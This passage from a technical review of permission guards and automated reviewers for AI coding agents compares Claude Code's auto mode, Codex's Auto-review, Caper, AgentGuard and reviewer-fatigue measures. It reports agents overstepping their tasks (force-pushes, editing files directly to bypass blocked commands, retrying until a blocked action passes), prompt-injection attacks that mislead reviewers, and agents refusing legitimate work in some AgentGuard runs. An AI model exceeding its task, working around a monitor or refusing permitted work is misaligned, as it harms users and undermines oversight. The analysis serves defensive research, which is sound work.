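Narrower categories might have settled more decisions. "Delete something" covered both a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the task, and an old work timesheet, which wasn't. Anyone who wanted to treat them differently had to choose "ask". This doesn't fully explain the preference for asking, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where every action in the script went beyond the task, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

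### Rules written from failures

Some systems learn rules from an agent's failures instead of a user's approvals. These rules forbid or discourage actions, so they don't directly reduce prompts to the user, but they give some idea of how many recurring cases a small set of rules can cover.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that checks after each step whether the agent has caused an incident. If so, it has the agent repair the damage where possible and then write a rule that blocks similar plans. People wrote the incident checks for the main tests. To see whether the new rules worked, Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times:

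| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

In the second round, AIR could add a rule or refine an existing one, and the number of rules didn't grow after that. Nine rules stopped all 54 coding incidents. But because the tasks were the same each time, the test mostly shows that the agents stopped repeating their own mistakes. It doesn't show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar tasks.

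There is little evidence on false alarms. AIR raised none on 85 harmless tasks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The test counted tasks that AIR wrongly flagged as incidents, so it may have missed harmless plans that the new rules would block. When a model wrote the incident checks, some were too narrow, such as one that mentioned only a metal fork in a microwave, and others were too broad and treated microwaves in general as a fire hazard.

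In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. To test the rules, they ran Claude Code with a small model on 100 tasks not used to derive the rules, each with a deliberate trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They ran each task three times with the rules and three times without.

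With AgentGuard's rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that did everything correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. This is good evidence that broad rules can carry over to new tasks, at least within the one code repository tested. But the agent also refused legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their grades. AgentGuard is also not strictly a guard, because its rules are instructions and nothing stops an agent that ignores them.

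*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a rule file in daily use, which coding agents read at the start of each session. When an engineer accepts a review comment about an agent's code and thinks the mistake could recur, the engineer adds a rule to the file. Engineers also refine rules but, as a design principle, don't remove them. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 over four weeks and 11 working sessions, with none added in the last week.

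Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw none recur in "74 cumulative post-rule session-exposures". This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they counted every session after a rule's introduction, even if the agent had no chance to make that mistake, and some sessions were for reviewing code or investigating incidents. They also had no comparison group without the rules. Four weeks is too short to tell whether the rules will become outdated, as exclusions in long-lived detection rules can.

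### Duplicates and conflicts

Rule bases that grow this way collect overlapping rules. Dai and Wang replace a specific rule with a general one only if that restricts no additional legitimate behaviour, and they keep the specific rule's exceptions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's engineers keep the more specific rule instead. Keeping the general rule causes more false alarms if it blocks actions and more misses if it allows them, so the safer choice depends on the type of rule.

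Aggarwal and Ghalaty found one real conflict among their 18 rules. One rule told agents always to close a class of resource after use, and another told them never to close one type of resource in that class. The contradiction came up in a code review, and the team narrowed the first rule. This was easy to resolve because the software framework determined the right answer. Two managers who disagree about which emails an agent may send have nothing similar to settle the question.

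*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system for such disagreements. It turns people's corrections into rules, merges those that agree, and replaces a person's earlier rule with their later one. If two people's rules conflict, the system follows the rule of whoever is using the agent. If that person has no rule, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies neither rule. Agents followed the corrections 95% of the time across 71 test scenarios, compared with 55% when the system only retrieved old session logs. But each scenario began with an empty memory, so the test didn't show what happens when hundreds of rules accumulate.

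Following the majority is risky for a guard, because if most reviewers are careless, they will approve almost anything. ConLeash instead asks the user when the most specific rules that match a call conflict. This fits the fail-closed principle but avoids fewer prompts.

*Agent Gym* (2026) has the clearest procedure for retiring rules. The system checks each new rule for duplicate names, clashing priorities and overlap with existing rules, and then a person must approve it. If a correction fires so often that it reveals a general fault in the agent, the developers should build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. This works for corrections, but an allow rule that fires constantly might be very useful or much too broad.

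### When a careless approval becomes a rule

If a guard turns approvals given without real review into allow rules, it automatically repeats each lapse. How much harm this adds depends on what the guard stores.

Suppose an agent proposes the same harmful action $k$ times, and the reviewer misses it with probability $m$ each time. With no saved decisions, an average of $km$ harmful actions run. If the guard saves the first decision, whatever it is, the average is still $km$, but now either all $k$ actions run or none do. If it saves only approvals and asks again after each refusal, the reviewer has to be right every time, and the average becomes

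$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[1-(1-m)^i\right]$$

For an action that comes up 20 times, this gives:

| What the guard saves | Harmful actions that run if $m$ = 10% | If $m$ = 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 17.3 |
| The first decision | 2.0 | 17.3 |
| Approvals only | 12.1 | 19.8 |

Saving only approvals does the most damage with a careful reviewer, because it loses most of the benefit of their care. A "don't ask again" button that applies only to approvals has this effect. The calculation assumes that each decision is independent. If a reviewer always misses the same harmful command, saving the approval adds no harm.

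If the reviewer's errors were independent, requiring two approvals before making a rule would cut the chance of a bad rule from 10% to 1% with the careful reviewer. With a reviewer who missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance would still be 75%.

People often create lasting permissions without much thought. Of Li and colleagues' 16 participants, 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. In the 113-person study, 33 of the 35 people with standing rules approved at least one overreaching action. If the guard had saved their approvals, those 33 would have ended one simulated day with at least one rule allowing something outside the task. Some of these rules would have been harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but 17 people also let the assistant read their private messages.

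The same problem affects systems that learn from reviewers' corrections. Aggarwal and Ghalaty warn that an incorrect rule amplifies errors because agents treat it as authoritative in every session. They also warn that careless reviewing can spoil a rule base faster than automated checks can catch the damage. Their own checks mostly confirm that the files are complete and correctly formatted, which wouldn't reveal that a rule is wrong.

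To undo a bad approval, somebody has to find the rule it created and remove it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined do, but users have to suspect that a rule is wrong before they look for it.

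## What lowers the load without giving up the protection?

The largest measured drop in approval prompts sent to people comes from having a second model answer them instead. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. It is harder to show that this preserves the protection, partly because the companies that sell these agents ran or paid for many of the tests.

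### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode so that most actions never reach a classifier. Claude Code takes each proposed action through up to four steps:

1. **Allow rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So does anything covered by the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
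3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a model that answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err toward blocking.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter wants to block the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it answers. This second answer is final.

The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Otherwise, the agent could persuade it to approve a bad action, or a hostile web page could give it instructions. But this means the model sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the model can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

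Anthropic measured both stages on its own employees' tool calls, on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions the filter caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

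In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger and then wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm. It recommends against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

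In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set that was new to Anthropic. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

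Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of its flagged sessions against 6.3% under manual approval. But the gap would disappear if the safety pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often for the same amount of harm.

### How does Codex's reviewer compare?

Codex's Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases, where it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The attack figure falls to 90.2% if the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

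OpenAI's reviewer scored 90.3% on invented cases, which are probably easier than real ones. Anthropic's caught 83% of real overeager actions and 94% of synthetic leaks, so these results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

Most of the roughly 200-fold drop in stops comes from the reviewer approving requests. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer denied only seven of 720 requests, which alone would have cut stops about a hundredfold. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials, which accounts for the rest of the drop.

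*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing post by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure is much smaller than OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared because Anthropic's measures working time rather than the number of approval requests, and the interruptions may include other questions for the user.

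Unlike auto mode's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more information but also exposes it to more manipulation. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, compared the two products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison mostly reflects differences between the models, because without these checks attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but too few attacks on Claude worked without auto mode to measure what it added.

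### Harm that the command doesn't show

Both products leave many actions unreviewed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file directly.

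The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it saw, with a miss rate of 70.3% and a false alarm rate of 31.9%. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The test also predates the changes made after Apollo's tests. But "clean up old branches" is this kind of request, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

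Another problem is that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. `make clean` normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but it runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists for it, and those could delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated workspace, and runs the command there with the network off. It then condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and secrets read. A model compares this report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

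They tested it on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of risky development requests, and on 102 tasks of their own in which the harm is hidden in a tool. They paired each of these 102 tasks with another that had the same command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | SABER tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
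| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same agent, reviewing model and surrounding software. However, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so Claude Code's users may get different results. They also designed the hidden-harm tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. The SABER result is less dramatic but more informative about ordinary risk. In that test, though, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper than with no reviewer.

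The most useful finding for the workload is that the reviewing model raised far fewer false alarms when it saw a command's actual effects. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it saw the conversation but no report, and just as many when it had to predict the effects from the code. Seeing the actual effects cut this to 1.0%. Caper's median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as a review without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second per allowed command.

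The method works only for effects that the system can contain. With the network off, a trial run of the remote branch deletion would show an attempt to contact the server, but not which branches the command would delete. A hostile program could also detect the trial and delay its harmful actions until after the trial.

### What does a false alarm cost if the agent can retry?

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent. It calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm may take a few seconds of computing instead of a person's attention.

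Let $t$ be the cost of a retry, $a$ the share of wrong denials after which the agent finds another way, and $F$ the cost when it doesn't. The cost of a wrong denial is then

$$D = t + (1-a)F$$

In OpenAI's illustration, the agent recovered from four of seven denials. Suppose a retry costs 10 cents and the agent asks the user when it can't recover, which costs $2 as in the earlier examples. A wrong denial then costs about 96 cents instead of $20. That is less than the cost of asking a person first, so by the earlier cost rule the guard should deny a doubtful action and involve a person only if the agent can't recover. The recovery rate is uncertain, though, because some of those denials were probably correct, and an agent may find it harder to work around the denial of something it needs.

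When denials are cheap, it also makes sense to tolerate more of them, so auto mode's second stage may not be worth using. At the example company, where 20 of 200,000 daily actions are harmful, adding the second stage would avoid about 16,200 wrong denials a day but let about two more harmful actions run. At $10,000 per harmful action, those would cost about $21,000. Avoiding the denials would save $324,000 at $20 each, but less than $16,000 at 96 cents each.

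However, the fast filter alone would soon use up the session's limit of 20 blocks. At its false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent reaches that limit after about 235 harmless calls, compared with 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of both stages together. The user would be answering prompts again within a few hours of heavy use. A setting between these two might be best, but Anthropic has published figures only for these two.

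Retrying also gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If the classifier missed each attempt independently with a probability of 17%, an agent that tried three versions would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for simple repeats, because a classifier that blocks one version will usually block a similar one. But an agent trying to finish its task may look for a version that passes. Both companies tell the agent not to work around a block.

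OpenAI instead ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. This limit seems better suited to long tasks, since a few false alarms spread over a day won't trigger it. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

### Fewer, larger decisions

An operator can also ask people to review a whole plan instead of each step. Users reject 39% of plans, but that isn't evidence that they catch dangerous steps.

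Plan approval works only if the guard can determine which later actions the plan covers. If the plan is to "tidy the repository", the classifier could mistake vague wording for consent, as it did in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. If the plan lists the 14 remote branches to delete, the user can review the list and the guard can check each deletion against it.

Sandboxes make many actions safe enough to run without asking a person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that safety should rest on fixed limits on files, network access and execution, rather than only on prompts or the model's behaviour. These limits don't weaken as people get tired. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can leak anything it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project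 can damage it.

If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox first. For instance, they can make a scratch folder writable, or allow `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, without allowing every `python` command. This takes some setup time. Operators can find the commands that cause the most requests in past review transcripts.

A third option is to let the agent make changes provisionally. YoloFS, the file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds all changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent also sees what each command changed and can undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and needed the user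 less.

YoloFS did worse on Wu and colleagues' hidden-harm tasks, where 35.3% of runs ended in harm. The test relied on the agent to undo the damage, so it doesn't show what a user would catch in the final review. That review might be the weak point, because a user who wants the finished work may accept 200 changed files as readily as they would approve a prompt. Staging also can't undo sending a password off the machine.

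### Clearer rules

A guard that checks each action against many rules can interrupt a lot of harmless work even if each rule is fairly accurate. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) measured how much the wording of the rules matters. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such a guard.

The study used decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text, to check synthetic tool calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". Each rule initially had only a one-sentence definition, and the study then added examples and counterexamples. A dry run, a move to the trash and a note that quotes a deletion command all resemble a permanent deletion, but they don't permanently delete anything.

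For Jev 1.14, the model that Agent Approve chose for its product, the results were:

| | Definition only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful properties detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False alarms per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 4.8% (12 of 252) |

If errors were independent, 23 rules with a false alarm rate of 2.49% each would interrupt 44% of harmless actions. The measured share was lower because errors often fall on the same actions. Still, low error rates per rule can add up, so an operator should count interruptions per action, not errors per rule.

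Detection improved on all 23 models in the comparison, and false alarms fell on 21. A single change rarely reduces both kinds of error, since moving a threshold always reduces one by increasing the other. On 16 new scenarios, Jev interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. Each check took a median of 120 milliseconds and cost about a twentieth of a cent.

Part of the improvement comes from how Beno graded the models. The models that wrote the examples were given the rulebook used for labelling, so the examples gave Jev information about where the graders set the boundary. When Jev had only the definition, some of its "errors" may have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. This matters less to an operator, who wants the guard to follow the operator's own boundary. But somebody has to set that boundary, and people writing standing rules for themselves mostly chose "ask".

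The test included harmless actions designed to look dangerous, so the 4.8% doesn't predict results in real work. Strong models did just as well when the examples described operations without naming specific commands, so an operator probably doesn't have to list every variant. But the guard needs to see the whole action. When the study cut 20 very long actions short, ten of the models went from detecting every harmful property to detecting 65.2% of them.

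For the branch deletion, the rule could be "deletes branches that other people use", with a merged local branch as a counterexample.

### Looking after the reviewers

Some cases will still need a person. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The same engineer now uses auto mode for all coding but switches back to manual approval before the agent posts comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at Gusto also switches back to manual approval for production systems. A vendor chose these customers as examples, but their choices fit the cost rule, because mistakes in such work are serious and hard to reverse.

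*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a given period. If requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The report also recommends tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they catch planted errors. It gives no measurements of the effect of these recommendations.

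Suppose, as in the earlier estimate from Anthropic's experiment, that reviewers' catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over their first 50 cases and then stays there. Each of the example's twelve reviewers handles about 168 cases and would catch 6.8% of harmful actions on average. Capping each reviewer at 50 cases would raise this to 11%, so the team would stop about two of the day's 19 harmful actions instead of one. The total hours wouldn't change, but the operator would have to spread them over 40 people who spend the rest of the day on other work.

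Rotating reviewers between the queue and other tasks can't raise the catch rate above a fresh reviewer's, and neither can a cap. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, either measure would help much less than it would with reviewers who start out careful and tire later.

A second reviewer could help more. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of harmful actions and either could block an action, together they would catch about 25%. In the example, that would stop about two more harmful actions a day, saving $22,000 at the invented costs. The extra labour would cost about $4,000, and wrong refusals would cost another $1,200 if the second reviewer refused 3% of harmless actions. The true gain would be smaller because people tend to miss the same things, but even a quarter of the $22,000 would cover the added cost. With reviewers this inattentive, however, denying every flagged action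 would be cheaper than using one reviewer or two.

An operator can use seeded tests to find out which of these situations they are in. Airport security uses a version called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A guard can do the same with permission prompts, as Anthropic did with its testers.

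Suppose the example company plants 40 such cases a day, which takes 80 minutes to review:

- After 20 shifts, the team has judged 800 planted cases. If it misses 10% of them, the operator knows its miss rate on such cases to within about two percentage points.
- Each reviewer has judged about 67, enough to know an individual miss rate of 10% to within about seven points.
- The harmful share of the queue rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, so a reviewer has more reason to look.

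The first two benefits are certain as long as reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. The third is harder to predict, because harmful cases would still be rare enough for people to miss many of them. Telling reviewers about their misses may matter more, because they rarely find out about them otherwise.

Reid and colleagues suggest making planted cases realistic by replaying real near misses. Someone with plenty of time first works out the right answer, and the operator then checks whether reviewers reach it under their normal load.

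They also suggest reserving some decisions for people, to keep their skills up and provide training data. At Codex's rates, the example company's automated reviewer would deny about 130 of 14,400 requests a day. People could check all of those in just over four hours and learn how many were false alarms. To find harmful requests it had approved, they would also have to sample the approvals, where harmful cases are much rarer.

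### Permissions that expire

A permanent allow rule stays in force until someone removes it, even if everyone has forgotten it. With an expiry date, the rule lapses unless someone renews it, and the guard goes back to asking a person for approval. Expiry is just as safe for exclusions in detection rules, because the alerts return when an exclusion lapses. It would be dangerous for deny rules, because harmful actions could run once the rule lapsed.

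Suppose a team adds ten allow rules a month, each rule lasts three months, and people renew half of those that expire. The number in force levels off at about 60, compared with roughly 320 after three years if the rules lasted as long as Sigma's exclusions. The team would make about 20 renewal decisions a month, far fewer than the prompts the rules prevent.

People can also start renewing rules by reflex. The guard could reduce this by showing which commands a rule has allowed since its last renewal, and by letting unused rules lapse without asking. If a rule for `python` has only ever allowed one script, the person can then easily replace it with a rule for that script.
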